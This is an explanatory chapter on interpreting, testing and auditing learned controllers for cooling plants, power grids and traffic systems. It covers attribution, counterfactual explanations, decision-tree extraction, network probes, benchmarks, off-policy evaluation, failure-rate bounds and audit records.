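Luo and colleagues built a set of these tests because prediction error had not revealed that their early networks ignored the setpoints. The team first worked out how a good network should respond. Cooling experts told them, for example, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. The team checked this using only past moments with similar outdoor conditions, and found that two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons. They turned a few dozen such relationships into tests. Each test changes one command in a recorded situation, holds every other input fixed, and compares the change in the network's prediction with the expected change.

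Software later generated so many tests that nobody could read all the results, so the team combined them into one score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{|\hat\Delta_{d,r}-\Delta_{d,r}|}{n_r}$$

Here $R$ is the set of relationships and $D$ is the set of recorded situations. The network predicts a change of $\hat\Delta_{d,r}$, the expected change is $\Delta_{d,r}$, and $n_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. For most relationships, $n_r$ was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy, the team chose a constant by hand because most of the variation in energy use came from the weather.

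Suppose a warmer setpoint should cut power by 6 kilowatts, and $n_r$ is 5 kilowatts. A network that predicts a cut of 5 kilowatts scores 0.2 on this test. A network that ignores the setpoint predicts no change and scores 1.2, even if it forecasts total power well.

The score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, the team limited the inputs for each group of predictions to the commands that directly affected it and a few carefully chosen readings. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, which was one reason the team discarded the old logs.

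An average can hide a serious fault. If a network is tested on 30 relationships and gets one badly backwards, with an error of 3, that error adds only 0.1 to the average, so the worst result is worth reading too. The tests cover only relationships that engineers already know. Some of the expected values may be wrong, because they come partly from records of past operation. If staff tended to run a second chiller when the first was in poor condition, the records would make running two chillers look less efficient than it is.

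### Which readings influenced the decision

Feature attribution ranks all of a controller's inputs by their influence on its output, whereas a sensitivity test checks a relationship that someone has already chosen. SHAP, a common attribution method, compares the actual output with the output for typical readings and divides the difference among the inputs.

Suppose a fan controller outputs 50 percent for typical readings. Replacing the typical temperature with today's raises the output to 60, replacing only the server load raises it to 55, and replacing both raises it to 80. Temperature adds 10 points if it is replaced first and 25 if it is replaced second, so its share is the average, 17.5. The load's share is 12.5, and the two shares add up to the 30-point difference. But they don't show that half of this difference arises only when both readings change.

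Chen and colleagues describe a study that applied SHAP to a learned signal controller at a simulated roundabout. Detectors further back from the junction had more influence, apparently because they indicate congestion better. A traffic engineer would probably find this reassuring.

Permutation importance, a simpler method, shuffles the values of one input among recorded situations and measures how much the results change. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) applies it to a neural network that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The network chooses among 219 actions, mostly ways of reconnecting equipment inside a substation. Its choices depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, especially one of them.

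Ranking inputs by how much shuffling each one changes the network's output is unreliable when inputs are correlated. If two thermometers measure the same water, shuffling either one may change little because the network can still use the other, so both will look unimportant. Shuffling outdoor temperature can also pair January weather with a July cooling load, a combination the network was never trained on.

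Operators can use attribution to decide which sensors to maintain most carefully and to detect when a controller depends on a reading with no plausible connection to its task. Attribution can't establish that a decision was good, since a bad controller may rely on all the right sensors.

### What would have changed the command

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. One way to find it is to look for the smallest change in the inputs that changes the action:

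$$\min_{s'}\ \lVert s'-s\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(s')\ne\pi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the alternative, and $\pi$ is the policy. For a speed sign showing 40 mph, the result might be that the sign would have shown 50 if traffic had been moving at 46 mph instead of 43. A traffic engineer can judge whether that is a sensible traffic speed at which to change the sign.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that such explanations helped people understand learned policies in controlled studies. But researchers have so far used them for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings, such as small grid worlds and Atari games.

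Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, propose using counterfactuals for power grids. Despite its title, the paper tests a training method. On a simulated grid with six substations, policies were trained repeatedly from situations in which they had acted unsafely. Across 50 runs per method, they overloaded lines less and earned more reward than policies with ordinary training. Counterfactuals are the planned next step, so the paper has no evidence that they would help a grid operator.

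Research on explaining decisions is more advanced for conventional grid software than for learned controllers. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) develops a method for explaining individual solutions, including decisions about which power stations to run. An explanation can refer to the software's objective and limits because they are already written as equations, which a neural policy does not contain.

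The nearest alternative may also be physically impossible, such as a large rise in cooling load with no change in water temperature. Engineers need a plant model to restrict the search to realistic states. Even a realistic counterfactual shows only the controller's threshold, not whether traffic would have been safer with the sign at 50. In a system that retrains every day, like the one in the cooling trials, the threshold may have moved by the time anyone examines the decision.

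### Extracting a decision tree

Attribution and counterfactuals usually explain one decision at a time, while policy extraction approximates the whole policy in a form that people or software can check more easily. That form is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the hall above 28 °C?" that ends in an action.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER. It works like this:

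1. Let the trained network control a simulated system, and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Give each state the weight $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return if the network keeps control and the second term is the expected return after the worst possible action. Draw a training set in which states with larger weights appear more often.
3. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard algorithm.
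4. Let the tree control the system, and record the states it reaches. Label each one with the action the network would have chosen there, and add these records to the earlier ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The tree has to take control during training because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach, and the training set must include examples of how to recover from them. Because the tree's size is limited, the weights favor records of decisions that matter more. If the worst fan speed lowers the return by 1 unit on a cool night and by 50 just after a chiller fails, a record from the failure is 50 times as likely to enter the training set.

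For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes (tests and final actions) matched the network's perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

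### What a tree reveals about the network

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. The tree played perfectly in tests. Using a verifier, they then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. They added one rule at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The verification took less than five seconds.

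The original network did not have this fault, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether it had others. Because the network may not share a fault found in the tree, engineers need to test the network in the same situation to find out. A proof about the tree applies to the network only in regions where someone has proved that the two always choose the same action. High agreement on recorded states is not enough, because the dangerous states may be among those where the two disagree.

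Dmitruka and Freivalds's grid study shows how far a tree can differ from its network. Using a simpler procedure than VIPER, they trained a tree with 100 possible endpoints on situations where at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test states. Its choice was among the network's top three 99.9 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because two actions dominated the network's choices.

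Each controller then ran the simulated grid for up to three weeks, 100 times. The grid kept running to the end in 3 runs when nothing was done, 37 with the network and 59 with the tree. The tree may have done better partly because the network's training had not fully converged and it still chose partly at random, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. Running the network with only its top-ranked action would test this explanation.

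The tree also relied mostly on tests of which connection points the equipment was attached to, whereas the network depended mainly on line loading. Reading the tree would therefore have given the wrong answer about what the network was responding to.

If the tree performs as well as the network, including in rare and dangerous conditions, it is usually better to run the tree, because every check then applies to the controller in use. The grid tree is not ready to replace the network. In one test it briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit, and Dmitruka and Freivalds say it would need independent safety checks and a fallback.

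### Whether to allow only readable controllers

Some researchers would use only readable models in high-stakes systems, at least where they perform about as well as the alternatives. Explaining a neural network requires a second model, which can be wrong, whereas engineers can directly read the tests that determine a decision tree's output. They can also edit the tree, as Bastani and colleagues did.

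The measured loss in performance is often small. Trees matched the networks at Pong and at balancing a pole on a cart, which needed only three nodes. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014, about 4 percent below the network's 4,189.

That last tree had 9,757 nodes, though, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always list the tests that led to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. On complicated plants, it may therefore not be possible to have both the low cost and the readability. Reading a small tree isn't enough either, because its rules don't directly show how the system will behave after many steps. For example, it took a verifier to find the fault in the 31-node Pong tree.

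I think readable controllers should be the default for small problems. The network on Interstate 24 chooses one of five speed limits based on four traffic readings and the limit at the next sign. If engineers divided each reading into 50 levels, there would be about 31 million possible inputs. A computer could tabulate the network's choice for each one and flag, for instance, any place where slower traffic produces a higher limit. Chen and colleagues describe research on signal policies designed so that their outputs can only rise or only fall as each input increases, which rules out such reversals. For a task this small, an operator should want evidence that a network does better than a simple rule before accepting the network.

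The cooling plants had 50 measurements and 12 outputs, so a decision tree that covered them well would probably be too large to read. Limiting the tree to a readable size could mean giving up much of the savings.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

Researchers can also look inside a network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this to find out whether a network that plays Sokoban planned ahead. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned from rewards alone, with no language and no built-in model of the game.

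The researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict something from a network's internal values. This network keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. From those numbers, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait for five moves before starting.

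Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so Bush and colleagues also changed the internal values. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. To make the network take the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the required direction to the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels in which this worked, with random patterns of similar size for comparison.

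| Layer changed | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely between sets of patterns, but the differences were large enough to be convincing, especially for the player's route. The network was using these internal plans to choose its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network and cites evidence that strong chess networks look a few moves ahead.

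The studies of grid and traffic controllers described above examine only inputs and outputs and do not look for plans inside the network. A comparable experiment on a cooling controller might probe the network for the load expected in an hour. If adding the pattern for "high load" made the controller cool the building early, that would be good evidence that it used an internal forecast.

Probing these controllers for plans would be harder than in Sokoban, where every square is visible and researchers can replay a level repeatedly. Even there, the researchers had to guess which concepts to look for, and a probe can't reveal a plan that nobody thought of. Some deployed controllers may have little hidden planning to find. The cooling system's look-ahead, for example, is an explicit 15-minute prediction followed by a search. Networks that process a history of readings, such as the transformer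 that Shamseldein tested for frequency control, seem better candidates for probing.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can provide the verbal explanation that other controllers lack, either by choosing the actions itself or by describing another controller's choices. Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the first approach with traffic signals in *OracleTSC*. Their model receives a text description of the vehicles in each lane, writes out its reasoning and chooses which movements get a green light. They trained it in simulation with a reward for shortening queues by more than a set amount, and a bonus when its chosen action matched most of eight sampled answers.

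Training the language model cut the average journey time at a simulated intersection in Hangzhou from 595 to 147 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for the best conventional learned controller. At an intersection in Cologne, the average was 53 seconds with the language model and 47 with the best conventional controller. Jacob and colleagues accept that the strongest black-box controllers still perform better, but their model produces reasoning that people can read.

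The value of that trade depends on whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the choice. Before training, the model's text was long and contradictory, and it confused the names of the signal phases. After training, it was short and confident. But the reward depended on queues and on agreement between answers, not on whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Jacob and colleagues say the text is not guaranteed to reflect the model's internal reasoning, and they did not test whether it does.

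The example of the improved text recommends keeping the eastbound light green because there are four vehicles in the most distant part of the road and none waiting. It doesn't mention traffic from the other directions, so a reader can't tell why eastbound vehicles should go first.

A separate language model that sees only a controller's readings and command will also give the same account of any two controllers that issue the same command, even if they reached it in different ways. If one of the early cooling networks lowered the condenser setpoint, the language model might well explain that colder water helps the chillers run efficiently. That is correct physics, but it doesn't describe how the network worked, because the network had ignored the setpoint altogether.

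Engineers can test these explanations by changing the controller's inputs. Suppose the setpoint fell, and the explanation is that the humidity dropped. They can rerun a copy of the controller with the earlier humidity restored. If the setpoint still falls, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete, since another reading may have been enough to lower it. They should repeat this over many decisions and compare the results with changes to readings that the explanations did not name. If reversing the named cause changes the command in 130 of 200 cases, but a comparable change to a randomly chosen reading does so in 120, the explanations are barely informative.

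When a model writes its reasoning before acting, engineers can also edit the text partway through and let the model continue. If they change "four vehicles" to "none" and it still chooses the eastbound light, that count probably did not affect the choice. They can test for omissions by changing the traffic data instead. In the Hangzhou example, they could add 30 waiting vehicles to the northbound road in one test and remove all waiting vehicles from it in another. If either change makes the model choose a different light, the northbound queue affected the decision and the explanation left it out.

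## Testing and auditing from operating records

Engineers have to run a controller to learn how a plant would fare after a month under its control, because probing a copy of the controller doesn't show this. They usually run it in stages, starting in a simulator, where a blackout does no harm. They then feed it recorded readings, and after that live readings with its commands disconnected, which is called shadow mode. If it still looks good, they let it run the plant for limited periods, and finally put it into service and keep monitoring it. Each stage is more realistic than the last but leaves less room for dangerous experiments.

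### Blackouts in simulated grids

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with several transmission companies, including France's RTE, to build *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tests for learned grid controllers. Each test covers a simulated month in five-minute steps. Lines go out of service for maintenance and, in the harder versions, fail without warning. The run ends early if supply can't meet demand or part of the grid is cut off. The score is the survival rate, the share of the month that the grid keeps running.

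In most tests, the controller relieves overloaded lines by switching them or by reconnecting equipment inside substations. This costs almost nothing, but one substation can have more than 65,000 possible layouts. For the easiest level, the researchers ranked the actions by how long the grid survived them and kept the best 50. The table gives results at that level for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

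| Simulated grid | PPO alone | PPO, acting only when a line passes 95% of capacity | The same, also restoring the original layout afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, unexpected failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, unexpected failures, batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

Two hand-written rules that copy what human operators do helped more than any choice of algorithm. Even with these rules, the larger grids collapsed within about nine days on average. Adding constraints through a Lagrange multiplier worsened the results, and on the smallest grid the constrained controllers overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones.

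These scores come from off-the-shelf algorithms with at most 48 hours of computing each, so a specialist team can do better. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that won a 2022 competition on a 118-substation grid. The system combined learned switching with a conventional optimiser that adjusts power stations. It survived 82 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the optimiser alone.

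A follow-up benchmark, described by Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, divides each grid among several controllers, as real operators divide theirs, and tests them on two years of simulated data. On the 14-substation grid, a team of learned controllers that switched equipment survived 79 percent of the time. A single controller that saw the whole grid managed 38 percent, and doing nothing managed 18 percent. The team's method failed at switching on the 118-substation grid. Adjusting power stations and batteries there was easier:

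| Controller, 118 substations | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Single learned controller (PPO) | 67% |
| Team of learned controllers (MAPPO) | 58% |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines | 34% |
| Doing nothing | 29% |
| Team trained by another method (MASAC) | 25% |

The last row shows why a benchmark should include doing nothing. Without that baseline, readers might mistake 25 percent for partial success. Results also transfer badly between designs. The rule of acting only near an overload brought PPO to 99 percent in the earlier benchmark but cut survival to about 20 percent for the teams that switched equipment. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule left these teams too few chances to practise moves that need several controllers.

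Even the best controller failed to keep the large grid running for the full week in many of the runs. The simulator leaves out very fast electrical changes, the details of protective equipment, and the rule that a grid must be able to withstand the loss of any single component. The researchers recommend further simulation, shadow mode and safety filters before wider use.

Average scores can hide a few very bad decisions. Fuxjäger and colleagues had their system plan a day's switching from a forecast, then tested the plan with different wind output. They raised or lowered all wind output by 10 percent, or raised it by 25 percent in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25 percent in the other. More than three quarters of the switching actions still left the grid less congested than doing nothing would have, but a small share left it far worse, with potentially disastrous overloads. An operator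 would want to see those cases individually, as well as the average.

### Traffic signals in unfamiliar traffic

Earlier tests of learned traffic signals compared them with fixed timetables, in the same traffic they had trained on. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They simulated one crossroads and trained one controller on a single demand pattern and another on three. They compared both with actuated control, the common system in which detectors lengthen or shorten each green light, and re-optimised this baseline for every traffic pattern.

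One learned controller was trained on a single traffic pattern and the other on three. On a pattern that both had seen, they cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the direction of travel. The researchers then tried a very different pattern, which scored 0.60 on a scale where 0 means identical to the first controller's training pattern. The first controller caused longer delays than the baseline for eastbound traffic. The controller trained on three patterns still did better than the baseline in most directions, though slightly worse for two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour used. The test differed less from this controller's training, because one of its three patterns was much closer to the test pattern, with a score of 0.35.

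Blocked lanes are a more severe change. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) simulated them on five road networks in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. The simulations had two random incidents an hour and drivers who slow down, change lanes or find another route. The table shows average journey times in seconds, in normal traffic and with incidents.

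| Network | Fixed timetable | Green for the busiest approach | Independent learned controllers | Learned controllers with regional managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 16 junctions | 205 → 214 | 145 → 161 | 146 → 192 | 216 → 234 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 76 → 117 | 135 → 158 | 92 → 150 | 88 → 127 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 295 → 309 | 302 → 334 | 243 → 263 | 253 → 282 |

In Ingolstadt, both kinds of learned controller beat the simple rules, even during incidents. In Cologne, the fixed timetable beat both kinds of learned controller, with and without incidents. The learned controllers' times come from the best stretch of their training, so the comparison favours them.

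Nguyen and colleagues also trained controllers without incidents and tested them with incidents. Journey times under the independent controllers rose 11 to 154 percent above their training level, depending on the network. Controllers trained without incidents often performed better in these tests than those trained with them. The controllers trained with random blockages may have learned responses that suited particular incidents, and none of the controllers had an input showing that a lane was blocked. More varied training helped in Kwesiga's study, where the vehicle counts showed the change in demand, but it may help much less when a controller's inputs don't show what has changed.

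A policy can even fail to transfer from one simulator to another. In *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (2025), Turnau, Da and colleagues trained policies in a simulator called CityFlow, then ran them in another, SUMO, with slower acceleration and braking to imitate bad weather. On a road with three junctions, the average journey took 121 seconds in CityFlow, 310 in SUMO with rain and 473 in SUMO with snow. Adapting the training to SUMO's behaviour cut the rain and snow times to 263 and 456 seconds. The policy accounts for only some of the increase, because traffic moves more slowly in snow under any controller, and Turnau and colleagues did not run a conventional one for comparison.

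### Searching for failures automatically

Random incidents are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one simulated day in 100,000 ends badly, an engineer needs about 300,000 random days for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Search software can get there sooner by learning from near misses. The engineer lists what may vary, such as the outdoor temperature, the servers' load and the time at which a pump fails, and sets a range for each. The software then looks for

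$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \rho(\pi,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is one scenario, $\Theta$ is the set of allowed scenarios, and $\rho$ is the margin by which the policy $\pi$ keeps within its limit. A negative margin is a failure.

Suppose a server hall must stay below 32 °C. Testing software tries 100 random scenarios, and the hottest reaches 30.5 °C. It keeps the ten hottest, alters each slightly in many ways, and runs the new versions. That batch peaks at 31.2 °C, and the next reaches 32.4 °C when a pump fails at four on a hot afternoon, just after the controller has slowed the fans. Alternatively, engineers can train a second policy to choose the disturbances and reward it for making the controller fail.

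Either method has to account for how plausible events are. Otherwise it will soon produce obvious results, such as the hall overheating when every pump fails at once. Engineers can narrow the ranges or subtract a penalty for unlikely events.

Marchesini and colleagues want future power-grid benchmarks to replace random line failures with a check of every single-line failure, or with an adversary designed for the controller under test. Single-line failures are few enough to check in full. A search becomes useful for pairs of failures, because their largest grid has 186 lines and testing every pair at each five-minute step of one day would take about five million runs.

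Some of the failures the search finds will be faults in the simulator, so an engineer has to look at each one. The real ones can go into a permanent set of tests that every later version of the controller must pass. A search that finds no failures is encouraging, but it doesn't give a probability of failure, because it looks for bad scenarios rather than typical ones.

### Replay and shadow mode on Interstate 24

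The speed-sign policy on Interstate 24 went through all these stages. Engineers trained it in a simulation of a two-hour rush on seven miles of road with eight signs, assuming that only 5 percent of drivers would obey them. They then tested it on a simulated copy of the 17-mile westbound route, with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and different compliance rates.

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran in shadow mode, also called open-loop running. It received live sensor data and chose speed limits, which were not shown to drivers. When the engineers disliked its behaviour, they adjusted the masks and guards and ran it again. They connected it to the signs only after this testing.

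Software releases follow a similar path. Zhang and colleagues describe five environments. Vanderbilt University hosts one for development, one for testing, and a mirror of the live system. The Tennessee Department of Transportation hosts a demonstration environment and the live system. A new version first runs on live data in the testing environment for about a month. It then connects to the traffic centre's software, and staff check its responses against a list. If it passes, it goes live, and engineers use the mirror to spot disruptions. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process, though some added data feeds or other functions rather than changing the policy.

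Shadow mode is a good way to find bad data, software faults and odd decisions, but the controller's commands are never carried out, so the readings it receives don't reflect them. If a shadow policy chooses 40 mph while the sign shows 60, the next readings describe drivers who saw 60. The effect on the readings may be small for speed signs that many drivers ignore, but it would be large in a cooling plant, where within minutes the water temperature would reflect the baseline's setpoints instead of the learned controller's.

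Recorded data allow a similar test after the fact. Zhang and colleagues replayed 15 weekday mornings, replacing the radar averages the policy normally uses with readings from the roadside cameras. The share of slowing drivers who would have received a correct warning rose from 88.6 to 94.0 percent, and false warnings fell from 1.6 to 0.8 percent. With a separate limit for each lane, correct warnings reached 96.1 percent. The road authority thus learned, without changing any signs, that better sensors might be worth buying. The replay assumes, however, that traffic would have moved the same way under the different limits.

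### Estimating a new policy from old logs

A replay shows what a new policy would command. Operators would also like to know how much energy it would use, or how long the queues would be, before they try it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from logs that a different policy produced. The usual method gives each logged decision a weight, as *Breaking Determinism* (2025) explains in a study of advertising auctions. The weight is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the old one would. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the full estimate:

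$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $x_i$ describes the conditions, $a_i$ is the logged action and $r_i$ its result. The old policy is $\pi_0$ and the new one $\pi$.

Suppose the old controller chose fan speeds at random, running some fans fast 80 percent of the time and slowly 20 percent. In 1,000 logged hours, the fans used 50 kilowatts in each of the 800 fast hours and 40 in each of the 200 slow ones. The new policy would run them fast 10 percent of the time and slowly 90 percent. Each logged hour is weighted by the new policy's probability of choosing that speed divided by the old controller's, so each fast hour gets a weight of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and each slow hour a weight of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The weighted average is 41 kilowatts, which is the correct figure for the new policy even though it has never run.

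Now suppose the old controller always ran the fans fast. Every hour has a weight of 0.1/1, and the estimate is 5 kilowatts, which is 36 kilowatts too low because the log contains no slow hours. The method works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, a condition that *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls full support. A deterministic controller, which always gives the same command in the same conditions, fails to meet this condition if the new policy does anything different.

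Most baseline controllers in plants are deterministic, like the rules that produced the Trane plants' old logs. If a setpoint never changed in the logs, no formula can recover the effect of changing it. A model fitted to the logs can still estimate that effect, but only by extrapolating.

Operating records from a deterministic rule can still give some information about the effects of its actions near the rule's thresholds. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) shows how to use cases close to the boundary between two actions. If a rule starts a second chiller at 500 tons of load, hours at 495 and 505 tons are nearly alike except for the number of chillers running. Comparing them shows what the second chiller does at about 500 tons, but not at 200 or 800. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) instead uses the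 randomness in what people click on, which has no equivalent in a chiller.

Operators could make their logs more useful by adding small random changes to the baseline's commands, within safe limits, and recording the probability of each. Even then, the method works poorly on long sequences of decisions, because their weights multiply. A cooling plant makes 12 decisions an hour. If each has a weight of 4.5, the hour has a weight of about 69 million, and a single unusual hour could determine the result.

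### Trials on alternate days

Logs can't settle how well a new controller performs, so someone eventually has to let it run the plant and separate its effect from the weather's. Suppose the learned controller runs for 300 cool hours at 180 kilowatts and 100 hot hours at 380, while the baseline runs for 200 cool hours at 200 kilowatts and 200 hot hours at 400. The learned controller averages 230 kilowatts and the baseline 300, an apparent saving of 70. But the learned controller saved only 20 kilowatts in either kind of weather. The other 50 came from running for more of the cool hours and fewer of the hot ones.

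Alternating the controllers daily, as in the Trane trials, spreads slow changes, such as dirt building up in a chiller, fairly evenly between them. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also runs on each day of the week once a fortnight. Comparing only hours with similar temperatures and loads corrects for the remaining imbalance. Leaving out the two hours after each handover removes most of the previous controller's influence, though a heavy building may store heat for longer.

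Alternation works only for effects that appear and fade within a day, so it can't measure wear on the machines. It is also slow, so Luo and colleagues could not test which parts of their design produced the savings. Each variant would have needed its own long trial alongside the full version. They also retrained their networks every day, so the reported saving is an average over many slightly different controllers.

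The same design is useful after a trial ends. An operator who returns the plant to the baseline for one day every two weeks, in varied weather, will have a current estimate of the saving and will notice if it shrinks. Staff also get regular practice with the fallback.

### How many hours without a failure

A trial of a few months can measure a 10 percent saving quite well, but it reveals little about rare failures. If the chance of failure in any hour is $p$ and the hours are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is

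$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If a controller runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour. This bound is the rate $p$ at which the chance of no failures in $n$ hours is 5 percent, so $e^{-pn}=0.05$ and $pn$ is about 3.

Zhan and colleagues ran a learned controller in a data centre for 2,000 hours without a violation, which gives a bound on the failure rate of 0.0015 per hour, or about 13 failures a year. Lowering the bound to 0.00001 per hour would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. A single failure in that time would raise the bound by more than half.

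Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose failure could hurt people, such as emergency shutdowns. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety levels for systems that work continuously and sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures for each level.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free running needed to show it |
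|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 34 years |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 340 years |
| 3 | 0.0000001 | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 34,000 years |

To demonstrate the upper levels, engineers combine failure data for individual components with strict rules for design and review, rather than waiting for enough operating hours to accumulate. Neither the data nor the rules carry over easily to a neural network. Under the same standard, operators may not claim a failure rate below 0.00001 per hour for an ordinary control system not designed as a safety system, and they have to add separate protection.

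Separate protection also makes testing manageable. Suppose the learned controller creates a dangerous situation at most once in 1,000 hours, and an independent shutdown system fails to respond to at most one in 10,000 such situations. Harm then occurs at most once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating the controller's rate takes 3,000 hours, or about four months, without a dangerous situation. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the systems fail independently, which they would not if both relied on the same thermometer.

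Running many copies of a controller at once adds operating hours quickly, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to test for flaws the copies share. The 67 signs on Interstate 24 accumulated about 296,000 sign-hours in their first six months, almost the 300,000 in the calculation above. But they all use the same network and monitor the same traffic, so one flaw could affect every sign on the same morning, and their combined record counts as only six months of testing for such a flaw.

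The formula also assumes that future hours will resemble the tested ones. A controller that ran for 2,000 hours in autumn has no record in a heatwave. If an operator expects most of the danger on ten very hot days a year, one summer provides only 240 relevant hours, and the bound after a summer without a failure is 0.0125 failures per hour of heatwave.

### What retraining does to the record

These hours are evidence only about the version of the controller that was running. Retraining changes the weights, and the new policy may behave differently in the very situations that matter. A controller retrained every day never accumulates more than 24 hours of operation with one version, and 24 hours without a failure give an upper bound of 0.125 failures per hour.

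Pooling records across versions is a reasonable way to estimate how safe the retraining procedure has been on average. The pooled record indicates whether tonight's version is safe only if the procedure, the data and the plant have all stayed much the same. A recalibrated sensor or a week of faulty data could break that assumption overnight.

Operators can limit the damage by retraining less often and by keeping the old version running until the new one has passed the stored failure scenarios and spent time in shadow mode. The month of testing before each Interstate 24 release does this. A daily schedule leaves time only for automatic checks, such as the sensitivity tests on the cooling networks. Evidence about the guard and the shutdown system stays valid after retraining if nobody changes them too, which is another reason to keep them separate from the learned part. Daily retraining doesn't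 seem worthwhile for most plants unless conditions change that fast.

### Records for an outside auditor

After an incident, an outside investigator may need to reconstruct a single decision. The investigator will need the following, whether or not the law requires the operator to keep it.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version | The weights, the surrounding code and any random draws together produce the command. Tuesday's weights may not reproduce Monday's. |
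| Inputs | The policy may not see the raw readings. On Interstate 24, software fills gaps in the data and averages speeds over 90 seconds first. |
| Proposed action | This is the policy's own choice, with a list of any options that a mask had removed. |
| Executed action | Other software may change a command on its way. In the Trane plants, the building management system could do so. |
| Overrides | The auditor needs to know which guard or person stepped in, when, and on what grounds. |
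| Constraint changes | Limits move. Traffic staff can lower the maximum speed for roadworks, and Trane relaxed several limits during the cooling trials. |
| Sensor calibration | A reading of 45 °F may mean something different before and after a technician corrects the thermometer. |

Every entry needs a timestamp from a shared clock. If the guard's clock is a minute ahead of the policy's, an override on a speed sign will appear to come two decisions late.

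An auditor can check the records by rerunning decisions from them. The auditor picks some decisions at random, loads the stored version of the controller, feeds it the stored inputs and limits, and compares the result with the command that the plant received. If the two differ, the records are incomplete or wrong. If they match, the auditor can change one input at a time to see what the decision depended on. The published code and data from Interstate 24 allow this for one morning peak selected by the team, but auditors should be able to choose which periods they test.

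The commands can match even when the readings are wrong, so the auditor also needs measurements that the controller did not use, such as those from the roadside cameras in Tennessee or a technician's own thermometer.

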